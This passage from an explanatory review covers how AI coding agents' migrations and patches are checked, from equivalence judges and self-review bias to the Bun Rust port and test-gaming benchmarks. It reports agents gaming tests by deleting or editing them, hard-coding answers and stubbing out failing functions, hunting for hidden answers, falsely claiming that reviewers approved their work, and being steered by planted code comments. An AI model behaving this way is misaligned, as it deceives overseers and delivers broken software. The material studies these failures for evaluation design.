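A judge that has to answer "same" or "different" must guess when it lacks information, and wrongly guessing "same" hides a regression. FEAGENT, the comparison tool by Kachroo and colleagues, can also return "unclear". It maps each program's functions, calls, branches and data, then uses the maps to list questions to settle, such as whether both versions reject a zero divisor with the same error.

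One model proposes inputs that could settle an open question, such as values on either side of a branch condition. Two separate model calls then predict what happens on each input. Each call receives only one of the programs and not the other call's prediction. The calls are kept separate because a model that reads both programs together may treat them as equivalent and distort its explanation of each to fit.

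In FEAGENT, ordinary software, not a model, compares the predictions and applies fixed rules. It returns "inequivalent" only if it finds a specific contradiction, or a stable mismatch on a permitted input that doesn't depend on unknown outside behavior. It returns "equivalent" only if every mandatory question has been answered and overall confidence is sufficient. It returns "unclear" if it can't match up the two programs, if repeated predictions disagree, or if the map of the code and the predicted runs support different answers. The team can then test those cases or give them to a person, although a tool that returned "unclear" too often would save little work.

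Kachroo and colleagues ran FEAGENT, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, on EquiBench's 1,200 Python pairs. Its verdicts differed from the published labels on 230 pairs. The researchers ran the programs and found that 216 of those labels were wrong, all because the benchmark had marked different programs as equivalent. In one pair, the programs add up the first 16 decimal digits of 10 divided by 3. The program that does exact long division returns 48. The other converts a rounded decimal number to text, which ends in a 5 instead of a 3, and returns 50. EquiBench labeled contest solutions equivalent if the contest site accepted both, and Li and colleagues had warned that the site's tests might miss faults.

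In the category with different algorithms, 111 of 400 labels were wrong, so a judge that got every pair right would have scored about 72%. In the early evaluation, o3-mini scored 84.2% in that category. If both evaluations used the same pairs, o3-mini must have agreed with dozens of wrong labels, so it missed many of the same faults that the contest's tests missed.

FEAGENT's other 14 disagreements count as errors. The researchers ran programs only where FEAGENT disagreed with a label, so its rate of missed differences is unknown. If every label it agreed with were correct, it would have judged almost 99% of the pairs correctly, a large improvement on the 2025 models.

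In a trial on SWE-bench Verified, FEAGENT examined 331 agent patches that had passed all their tests and flagged 109 as behaving differently from the developers' fixes. Running the code confirmed the difference for 94 of these patches, failed to reproduce it for 14 and left one undecided. A flag is therefore strong evidence of a difference, though not always of a fault. Nobody has measured how reliable FEAGENT's "equivalent" verdicts are.

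### Models that review their own code

In the study of Python 2 conversions, Reddy and colleagues also asked each model whether the function it had converted preserved the original behavior. They asked in a separate call that did not identify the code as the model's own, so a second copy of the model was reviewing it. The models approved 83 (31.7%) of the 262 conversions that had changed behavior.

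Individual models varied widely around this average. Six of the eleven approved none of their faulty conversions, while one approved all 25. How often a model made mistakes did not predict how well it recognized them. The model with the highest share of faulty conversions, 65%, recognized every one. These rates cover only faulty conversions, so a model that rejected everything would also get a perfect score.

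A reviewer's explanation can sound well informed and still support the wrong verdict. Some of the wrong approvals included the fact that should have prevented them. In one, the model that approved all its mistakes correctly described how division differs between Python 2 and Python 3, then concluded that behavior was unchanged because both versions used the same division operator.

Having a model review code in the session that produced it adds another problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own patches for real bug reports in three settings. The model rated its patch in the reply that contained it, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a fresh context that presented the patch as supplied by the user. The researchers then ran the tests and calculated how often a patch that passed got a higher rating than one that failed. A perfect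 reviewer scores 1 on this measure, called AUROC, and a random one scores 0.5.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In the same reply | 0.89 |
| In answer to a follow-up question | 0.92 |
| In a fresh context | 0.99 |

The scores fell mainly because models rated incorrect patches higher in the original session. In another experiment, planted code comments, written to look like instructions from the maintainers, led models to write insecure patches. In one of the study's settings, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it reviewed the patch within the original session. Letting models reason longer before rating did not reliably help.

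Telling a model that it had written the code typically changed the score it gave by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The larger effect came when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. A team can therefore avoid the problem fairly easily by copying the change into a new session. Khullar and colleagues studied short exchanges with ten models released by 2025, so the size of the effect in a coding session with hundreds of steps is unknown.

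*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) reports much lower accuracy. Its ten coding agents were right 53% of the time when asked whether an implementation was correct. The study gave them chains of 20 consecutive requests in 140 open-source projects. They completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of those in chains. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, and after an undetected mistake the next request failed about twice as often. The judges in Ugare and Chandra's study had an easier question because they could compare two patches and read the tests that would decide the answer, whereas checking an implementation against a request requires the model to work out the right behavior for itself.

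### Checks that disappear in a rewrite

A reviewer of a large refactoring has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. *Agent Refactor Reporting*, by the agent-testing project assay, was prompted by a case in which an agent reported that a migration was finished although old code remained. The researchers took completed refactors of a company's TypeScript code, removed one behavioral check, and gave the result to agents along with a log of the session that had supposedly written and approved the refactor. A hidden test failed until an agent restored the check.

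| Refactor | Sessions in which the agent restored the check |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new modules | 36 of 36 |
| Rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |
| Rewrite of 693 lines | 2 of 17 |
| Rewrite of 2,782 lines | 8 of 74 |

When code had only moved, the log showed the old and new versions side by side, so a missing line was easy to spot. After a rewrite, the old check might correspond to a few words inside a new function, or to nothing. The agents in the largest rewrite ran on 12 models. They restored missing old behavior in 8 of 51 sessions, and restored the check in none of the 23 sessions where it belonged to a new fix.

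The researchers suspect that agents need a visible counterpart for each old check, but they caution that their sessions don't isolate this cause, because the refactors also differed in size and design. The study is also small. All the code came from one company, and the 74 sessions repeated three omissions in a single rewrite, so they are not 74 independent tests. In 11 other sessions on another refactor, no agent restored the check and 10 declared the work complete, but the experiment had blocked edits to the files where the repair belonged. assay was originally designed to test whether agents trust their own approval more than a teammate's, but it did not answer that question.

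If the suspected cause is right, a team could ask the judge to first list every check in the old code, then find each one in the new code. The team could also have the agent keep the old structure during the first pass of a migration and reorganize the code only after someone has compared the two versions.

### Whether author and judge miss the same faults

The main objection to model judges is that they may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the change. Ugare and Chandra's judge missed 12 of 70 differences, or 17%. A second judge with the same miss rate would reduce the share missed to about 3% if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but would leave it at 17% if it missed exactly the same differences. Supporters of model review reply that using a separate context and a different model reduces the overlap.

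The results on self-attribution bias support using a separate context for review. The same model rated its own patches much more accurately when they appeared in a new conversation, so part of the problem was the setting rather than missing knowledge. A fresh context can't supply missing knowledge, however, and the models that approved their own faulty Python conversions did so even with a fresh context.

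Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for using a different model as the judge. Reddy and colleagues tested 11 models from seven families and compared which functions each one converted wrongly. The correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.52, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. On each of a few functions involving division, at least eight of the models failed however the researchers worded the request.

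However, several models that got the division wrong recognized the fault when they reviewed the result. Having one of them review the work of the model that approved everything might have caught most of its errors, but the researchers did not test reviews by other models. Changing the model evidently did not solve the problem in assay's largest rewrite, where agents on 12 models restored the check in only 8 sessions in total. Those agents had all read a log in which the supposed author approved the work, which may have pushed them to approve it too. None of these studies counted the faults that both an author and an independent judge missed, so the size of the overlap remains unknown.

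Teams can estimate how well a judge catches faults in their own code by planting some and counting how many it finds, much as in mutation testing. The faults should include mistakes that the agent itself has made. Khullar and colleagues found that reviewers that scored 0.89 and 0.92 on their own patches scored 0.99 on patches from another source, even when the conversation presented those patches as the reviewer's own. Testing only with patches from another source would therefore have made self-review look almost perfect. Trials with planted faults also measure only how well the judge catches unintentional mistakes, and an agent trying to deceive the judge could choose faults the judge tends to miss.

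A judge's reports of differences are more useful than its approvals because someone can check them. If the judge names an input on which the two versions supposedly behave differently, the team can run both on it, as Kachroo and colleagues did, so false alarms are easy to dismiss. If the old program no longer runs, a person can at least read the lines the judge cites. Some teams tell the reviewing model to search for faults instead of asking it whether the change is acceptable, as in the Bun rewrite.

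Even a simple outside signal helps. When Gupta's agents failed a request, telling them once that the result was wrong and letting them try one repair raised the completion rate in chains from 51% to 59%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found that some agents falsely claimed review agents had approved their changes. The signal therefore has to be independent of the agent's own account of its work, and a team should take the verdict directly from the reviewer.

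## What happened in migrations of whole codebases

Several companies used agents to migrate whole codebases in 2026 and checked the results with a mix of tests, output comparisons and AI reviewers. Most of their published accounts focus on speed and cost. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) also explains which faults the checks missed.

### How Bun moved from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and developers download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. The team kept having to fix memory leaks, as well as crashes caused by code using memory it had already freed. Rust frees memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use freed memory. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner rewrote it in Rust with a pre-release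 version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This account of the model's work therefore comes from the company that sells it.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it. Porting one part at a time would have required temporary code to connect the old and new parts, so Sumner chose to port everything at once. The Rust code was to look like a mechanical translation, with the same architecture and as few changes in behavior as possible. Improvements to its style could wait until after the release.

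Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Memory needed separate rules, because Rust code has to make explicit how long each piece of data stays valid and Zig code usually doesn't. Agents traced every field of every data structure through the program and proposed an answer for each. Two other agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a table for the translating agents to consult.

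The next step was a trial on three files, according to Anthropic's (2026) guide to large migrations. One agent translated the files by following the rules, while another translated them the way an experienced Rust programmer would. A third agent compared the two versions and wrote new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files.

For the full translation, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The agents didn't compile anything at this stage. When they later did, they had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. Some agents removed errors by replacing failing functions with empty stubs, and some wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify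 it, and both habits stopped within hours. He handled most problems this way, by changing the instructions rather than repairing the code by hand.

Sumner merged the result on May 14, 2026, after 11 days. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

### The reviewers and the test suite

Each reviewer started in a fresh context, saw only the diff and not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a translated function called an outside library to close a data channel. The library finishes closing a channel later, but Rust freed the channel's memory as soon as the function was done with it. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the bug.

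Sumner describes three faults of this kind that the reviewers caught but doesn't count the faults they missed, so the reviewers' detection rate is unknown. The reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code. Sumner read much of the Rust alongside the original Zig and checked that the reviewers were noticing discrepancies between the two.

The strongest check was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in TypeScript and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions, each of which compares a result with an expected one. The macOS and Windows runs also had more than a million assertions each. In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. The team skipped or deleted no tests, and Sumner merged the code once every test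 passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

The agents could see these tests and kept working until the tests passed, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than the same score on held-out tests, which a team hides from the agent and uses for later evaluation.

One test failed because the Rust version of Bun's parser for TOML, a configuration file format, could handle deeper nesting than the old parser. The test was meant to check that Bun reported an error instead of crashing when the parser ran out of stack, the memory that holds a program's unfinished function calls. It used a file with tables nested 25,000 deep, which was too deep for the old parser. The Rust parser uses less stack, so it read the whole file and returned the right answer instead of the expected error. The complete suite later passed, so somebody must have changed either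 the test or the parser. If they edited the test, a count of skipped and deleted tests would not include that change.

### Nineteen regressions

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four and attributes most of the 19 to code that looks the same in both languages but means something different.

The first involved an assertion inside the program itself, which stops the program if a condition is false. In simplified form, the two versions were:

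```
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);        // Zig
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);   // Rust
```

The call inside the assertion has to run because it adds a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. Zig runs the call in every build, but Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from the release builds that users receive. As a result, some pages that used the React framework broke when their code changed, although debug builds still worked. A test of this kind of update would have caught the regression only if it ran on a release build. An automated search for `debug_assert!` lines that change data could have found it without running the code.

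The second regression affected text in UTF-16, an encoding that stores text in two-byte units. If the text had an odd number of bytes, Bun's Zig code ignored the last one. The Rust function that replaced this code stops the program, so one malformed file could crash Bun. Differential fuzzing could have found the difference, but probably not with random bytes, because the fault appears only if the text begins with a particular two-byte mark. Only one random input in 65,536 does. A fuzzer that started from valid UTF-16 files and cut bytes off the end would have found the fault almost immediately.

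The third came from an unfinished piece of translation. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that grows by adding blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in Zig, but an agent had temporarily set the size to 64 in Rust, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value. None did. The published figures imply a list with 8,192 places of its own and 4,095 usable blocks, which gives these limits:

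- Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names
- Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Some real projects exceeded the lower limit and triggered an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, an attempt to write one place past the end of the list of blocks. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version didn't check for such writes and could have corrupted memory. Rust does check, so the program crashed. Crashing is arguably better than corrupting memory, but nobody had triggered the bug under the old limit. A stress test with 300,000 long filenames would have exposed the regression, as would a text search for comments that promise a later change. That search takes seconds and should be routine before merging a port.

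The fourth was cosmetic: the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`. Bun's messages contain markers such as `<r>`, which it replaces with terminal color codes. Zig replaced the markers at compile time, before the program inserted any names. The Rust function searched the whole finished message, including the inserted names. When a package name was a clickable link, the invisible code that ends the link ran into the next marker and garbled the name. A characterization test of the exact terminal output would have caught this, but a test that checked only whether the right packages were updated would have missed it.

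Rust's compiler accepted all four faults because none breaks the language's rules. Rust versions of other software have had similar problems. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), the Rust tools that Ubuntu adopted for basic commands such as copying files drew 44 security advisories, none of them for memory bugs.

Since the merge, the team has fuzzed every parser in Bun around the clock. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner doesn't describe comparing the parsers' output with that of the Zig version, which could also have revealed files that the two versions read differently without crashing. Such a comparison gets harder as the team deliberately changes the Rust version's behavior. Version 1.4.0, the first in Rust, already fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig version.

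### Use and criticism

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison published a command that prints the version of Bun inside Claude Code, and the result was 1.4.0. The rewrite therefore reached a widely used product, but a single application uses only some of Bun's features. Sumner's count of 19 regressions also dates from July 8, when other users could get version 1.4.0 only as a preview, so it excludes any they reported after the full release.

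Critics objected mostly to how the team works. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He recalls describing Sumner years earlier as someone who moved fast and took on problems too early, learning a lot but producing mediocre engineering. If the same habits explain Bun's memory bugs, the case for leaving Zig is weaker than Sumner suggests, but that wouldn't show that the port changed Bun's behavior. Hulk in Public, in *I’ve Given Up on Bun*, stopped using Bun because of its development process and had no complaint about either language. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the rewrite as careful engineering, citing the written rules, the trial run and the adversarial reviewers.

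### A port without an inherited test suite

Most old programs don't have a million test assertions that work in any language, and neither did the internal tool that Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, moved from Python to TypeScript. Each release of the tool took about 30 minutes to build. According to Anthropic, hundreds of agents produced 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, and one step that used to take eight minutes now takes two seconds.

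Krieger redesigned the program, so reviewers couldn't compare the two versions line by line as they could with Bun. The rules were a design document, which adversarial reviewers searched for flaws before any translation began. Krieger then ran the whole migration, revised the rules and the process, threw the code away and started again. The third run produced the version the team kept.

To check behavior, Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the outputs. Krieger treated any difference as a bug, assigned each failing scenario to its own agent, and continued until all seven passed. A final check compared every command's output with that of the Python original.

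Seven scenarios is a very small sample. If they were a random sample of what users do, seven matches would still be consistent with the versions differing in up to 35% of uses, by the same formula that gave 0.15% for 2,000 inputs. The scenarios weren't random, and each one probably exercised a lot of code, so the figure is only a rough guide. Krieger evidently wanted more evidence. Claude designed a larger set of tests that used the whole program, ran them on four successive nights and fixed what broke. The runs turned up small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have predicted. Anthropic doesn't report how many regressions users found afterwards, so nobody can compare the number with Bun's 19.

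### Testing the judge on broken code

Anthropic recommends that a team prepare the judge, which determines whether the new program is acceptable, before translating anything. The team first sorts the tests into those that use the program from outside and those that call its internal functions. Agents rewrite the outside tests to run on both versions, and other agents check that the rewritten tests are as strict as the old ones. The team then runs the judge on the original program, which should pass, and on deliberately broken code, which should fail.

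The last step guards against a judge that approves everything. Suppose a team writes a script to compare the shop's Python and TypeScript programs, but a typo makes it run the Python program twice. The script will report that every price matches, however bad the translation is. Running it on the original would not reveal the mistake, because the team expects a pass. If the team changes the TypeScript program to charge double and the script still reports a match, the team will know the script is broken.

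The choice of faults matters, as it does in mutation testing. Bun's regressions include better examples than a doubled price, such as a necessary call that runs only in debug builds, or a size limit reduced to a fraction of its old value. The judge also has to run on the build that users will receive.

### GitHub's incremental migration

GitHub moved its Copilot software to Rust one part at a time, the method Sumner had rejected. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), the company's own account, says a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) puts the cost of model usage at roughly $120,000. GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the port, but teammates reviewed the work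 and built the code that connects the new software to other programs.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that an interface called N-API let Rust components run inside the existing program, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions throughout. An incremental port like this makes failures easier to trace than a port done all at once, where any of a million new lines could be at fault. When something breaks after one component has moved, the team can check that component first and switch back to the old one.

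The steps were still large. InfoQ reports 128 pull requests, which works out to an average of more than 6,000 lines each, about a hundred times the median at the company He and colleagues studied. InfoQ lists human review among the safeguards, but Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. By late August, GitHub (2026) was telling users that its command-line tool ran on the new Rust software, with a terminal interface still in TypeScript. In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust version runs 3 to 21 times as fast as the old one, depending on how other programs connect to it. These results confirm that the migration achieved its purpose, but they don't measure whether behavior stayed the same.

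### Twenty migrations under controlled conditions

The company accounts describe one project each. SWE Refactor Bench, by Hong and colleagues, measures how often agents succeed when they work alone. Its 20 tasks are migrations of real open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib. Seven change the programming language, seven the framework, three the platform, and three the build tools. The agents had 6 to 30 hours per task, no network access and a working copy of the original. Eight models, at various effort settings, made 520 attempts.

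Hong and colleagues first check that a migration has happened at all, because tests can't establish this. They recorded the expected answers by running the original program, so any submission that still contains that program passes, however many tests are added. Some agents copied the C code into a new file and changed only the file's suffix. In other submissions, a thin layer of Rust passed every request to the old C code. A team that relied on tests alone would have accepted these as flawless migrations and still had all its C code to maintain.

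In this first stage, the migration audit, a language model compares the two codebases and answers specific questions about whether the old technology is gone. It must cite evidence for each failure, and the majority of three separate answers decides each question. Two human researchers independently judged 156 of the attempts and agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model's judgment was stricter.

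The second stage runs 130,118 fixed behavioral checks across the 20 tasks. The agents never saw these checks, and a submission must pass every one for its task. In the third stage, six agents each get an hour to find a remaining difference, which they must demonstrate with a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version every time.

| Type of migration | Attempts | Passed the audit | Also passed every fixed check | Also survived all six agents |
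|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 |

Only 5.4% of the attempts passed all three stages. Another 30 attempts passed every fixed check but failed the audit. For 13 of the 20 tasks, no agent produced a full solution. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, succeeded on 5 of the 20.

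Many failed attempts came close to passing. Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, and 18 failed exactly one. Four models failed the same single check out of 21,769 when they moved a website from the Vue framework to React. The original site redirected visitors from `/` to `/#/`, and the new versions didn't, which would break existing bookmarks and shared links.

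The six agents found stranger differences. An old library for reading YAML, another configuration format, accepted a comma as the decimal point in a time because Go's standard library does. The Zig translation treated the same value as ordinary text. The rule wasn't in the YAML library's own code, so an agent that read only that code wouldn't have found it. When agents did find a difference, they took a median of 17 minutes.

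Whether a submission survives this search depends on which agents examine it. The two agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 found a difference in more than half of the submissions they examined, while the other four found one in about a quarter. Without the two strongest agents, 46 submissions would have survived instead of 28. Better models may well find faults in some of those 28.

Only 4 of the benchmark's 182 attempts at language migration succeeded, and differences in supervision, testing and spending may explain why Bun's migration went better. Sumner watched the agents for 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong, and the agents could run the full test suite any number of times. The usage for Bun also cost about 2,200 times as much as Opus 5's average task at its best setting. Before merging, Bun passed only the equivalent of the benchmark's fixed tests, and its 19 regressions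 are the kind of difference that the benchmark's third stage is meant to detect.

The audit also depends on a view of what counts as a migration. Of the 30 attempts that passed the tests but failed the audit, five were Rust rewrites of cmark, a C program for formatting text. They failed because they copied the original statement by statement, including its manual memory management. Sumner deliberately did something similar with Bun to make the translation easier to check, and planned to improve the Rust later. About 4% of Bun's new code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all of Rust's memory rules.

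### A refactoring with no oracle and no human review

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) reports that an agent called AICode changed 189 files in a 717,725-line application, with no existing tests for the new behavior and no human review of the code. Previously, users had to keep a panel open while an AI model wrote its reply. After the change, they could close and reopen the panel without losing or duplicating any text. The work took three days and cost $2,430.

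The agent first turned a 20-line request into a 55-page specification. It compared the specification with the existing code 14 times, correcting mistakes each time, and then wrote the new code. It checked the new code against the specification 17 times, stopping when two checks in a row found nothing. Altogether it corrected 201 defects. The author then used the application for about 30 sessions and saw no bugs.

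*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* includes the author's answer to a reader on the Hugging Face website, who asked what the ground truth had been and how the author knew that the agent had resolved ambiguities correctly. For example, the agent had to choose the order in which a reopened panel would load, replay earlier text and receive new text. The author answered "I don't" and explained that the task was too complicated for one person to check; the evidence was that the application worked.

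That evidence is thin. Two checks that found no defects could mean that none remained, or that the agent couldn't recognize the ones that did. Even if the 30 sessions were a random sample of real use, the true failure rate could be almost one session in ten, and a fault like closing a panel at the wrong moment might occur much less often than that. The author also built AICode, used it to write the application, and picked this change from about 4,000 commits.

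The project also had a partial oracle. Nothing existed to compare the new panel behavior with, but the application's thousands of other features should have stayed the same, and the previous version could serve as a reference for those. The reader asked whether anyone had compared the two versions on a sample, and the author's reply describes only manual testing. The author published more than 1,500 pages of specification and session logs, which let others inspect the process but can't show how the finished program behaves.

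### What company accounts can show

Companies have more reason to write about a successful migration than a failed one. Anthropic says its developers migrated ten code packages in a month, but describes only two. It also says that the worst outcome is now to delete the branch (the separate copy of the code) and try again. Teams therefore lose little when an attempt fails, but they also have little reason to write about the branches they deleted. If every attempt in SWE Refactor Bench had been a company project and only the successful teams had published, readers would have read about only 28 of the 520 attempts, all of them successes.

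The companies also sell the tools they describe. Anthropic used Claude, and GitHub used Copilot to port Copilot. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026), published by GitHub's owner, Microsoft, describes moving another Copilot product from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

These accounts are still good evidence that such migrations are possible. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticizes a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". It calls the idea that a few engineers could modernize systems of several million lines in months dangerously naive. Sumner has since merged a million new lines in 11 days. But the essay is about old systems in places such as government and finance, and Bun had the advantage of a language-independent test suite, which many of those systems lack.

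The accounts are most reliable where they admit regressions, because companies have no reason to invent them. Sumner's four examples include the code and the numbers of the public bug reports, so outsiders can check them. The total of 19 is less informative, because two ports with the same number of hidden differences could produce very different totals if one had millions of users and the other a single team. A company could make its next account much more useful by saying how many migrations it had started and giving outside testers both versions to compare.

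## How coding agents game test suites

The agents that ported Bun could see its tests, and they kept changing the code until every test passed. Implementing the correct behavior isn't always the easiest way to pass a test, so agents sometimes delete a failing test or write code that treats it as a special case.

### What counts as test gaming

Test gaming means making tests pass without doing what the tests were written to check. Suppose an agent translates the shop's half-price function from Python to TypeScript. An old test expects a 101-cent item to sell for 50 cents, because Python rounds 50.5 to the nearest even number. The TypeScript version returns 51, so the test fails. The agent ought to reproduce Python's rounding rule, but it could also get a pass in other ways:

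- weaken the tests, by deleting this one or changing its expected price to 51
- hard-code the answers, by storing the expected result for every price in the test file
- special-case the input, by keeping the wrong rounding rule and adding a line that returns 50 when the price is 101
- interfere with the scorer, by changing the software that runs the tests so that it always reports a pass

After any of these edits, the suite passes, but a 105-cent item sells for 53 cents instead of 52. An agent can also copy an existing solution. In SWE Refactor Bench, some agents copied the old C code into a new file.

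An agent can also produce the same wrong price innocently, without making a test pass for the wrong reason. If no test used an odd price, the agent might never notice that the two languages round differently, which would be an honest bug. It might misread the request, decide that the shop wants ordinary rounding, and say that the old test is out of date. Or it might run out of time, leave the solution incomplete, and report that one test still fails.

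Edited tests are the hardest to classify, because many large changes, such as renaming a function, require them. Bun's test of deeply nested files, for example, expected an error that the new parser no longer needed to give. If an agent explains why it changed an expected value, a reviewer can reject the change, but if the agent changes the value silently, the reviewer may never know that the change was open to question.

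### Why training and search favor it

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is the share of tests that pass, gaming the tests scores as high as a real solution. If a model solves a hard task properly in 2 of 100 attempts and games the tests in 6, three quarters of the high-scoring attempts are gamed. On an easy task with 90 proper solutions, the same 6 would be about 6% of the high-scoring attempts.

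Searching over many versions of a program can favor gaming even when the model isn't trained. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) had agents build large programs from scratch, including a C compiler. A search program called AIDE repeatedly prompted a coding agent for a new version and built on whichever version passed the most visible tests. One version, a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

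For another version, the agent ran the visible test programs through the computer's existing C compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Instead of compiling each program, this version looked it up in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler.

Longer searches can make gaming worse. In earlier experiments on speeding up GPU programs, Zhao and colleagues compared how often the visible score improved with how often real workloads ran faster. The difference between the two rates was 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100. They also cite a benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

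### Tests that contradict the request

It is often hard to tell from a passing result whether an agent gamed the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the request. A language model changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the request. For example, if the request is for a function that recognizes prime numbers, a changed test might require it to reject 7.

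In the "one-off" tasks, a false expectation replaces the true one. In the "conflicting" tasks, the false expectation appears beside the true one, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. Agents were instructed to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass means that the agent broke the instructions.

On tasks made from real bug reports in SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed 49%, and all eight models averaged 38%. Gaming was much rarer on short contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

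The models also differed in how they gamed the tests. Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their gamed passes on the conflicting tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, returned objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted calls to a function so that it could return two different results for the same input.

These rates overstate the harm in one respect because, as *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) points out, many of the gamed passes corrected a test that was wrong, which a developer might welcome. An agent that deletes the false assertion that 7 is not prime still leaves a working prime checker, whereas one that special-cases 7 to pass the test breaks it. But the agents were explicitly told not to change the tests, and an agent that overrules a test during a migration may be wrong about whether the test or the code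 is at fault.

### Gaming when an honest solution exists

Gabor and colleagues also measured gaming on problems that agents could solve honestly. They gave three commercial agents 154 hard contest problems and put the visible tests and the script that runs them in a folder the agent could edit. They held back up to ten more tests per problem without telling the agents. The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests.

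| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests or the script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic solution works for many inputs without solving the problem. For example, it might compute the correct answer for small inputs but return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues count heuristic solutions as misbehavior but not as reward hacking, since they could be the agent's best effort. Gemini deleted test files only after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up.

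On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or contained errors. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Nine problems are too few to give precise rates, but agents evidently game tests far more often when honest solutions can't pass.

Gabor and colleagues later added models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They found that gaming declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but found no significant trend across all companies. They warn that newer models solve more of this fixed set of problems, so gaming may now occur on harder tasks instead.

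Results from November 2026 support that warning. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the developers' fix, then the version-control system's stored data, and then the whole file system for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the source. Gui argues that they learned to do this in training environments that do leak answers. The results fit that explanation, but observing models after training can't establish how they learned the behavior.

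Agents use answers when they can find them. NIST, the US standards agency, describes tests on SWE-bench Verified in which its AI center gave agents internet access so they could install software. Some agents used it to look up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

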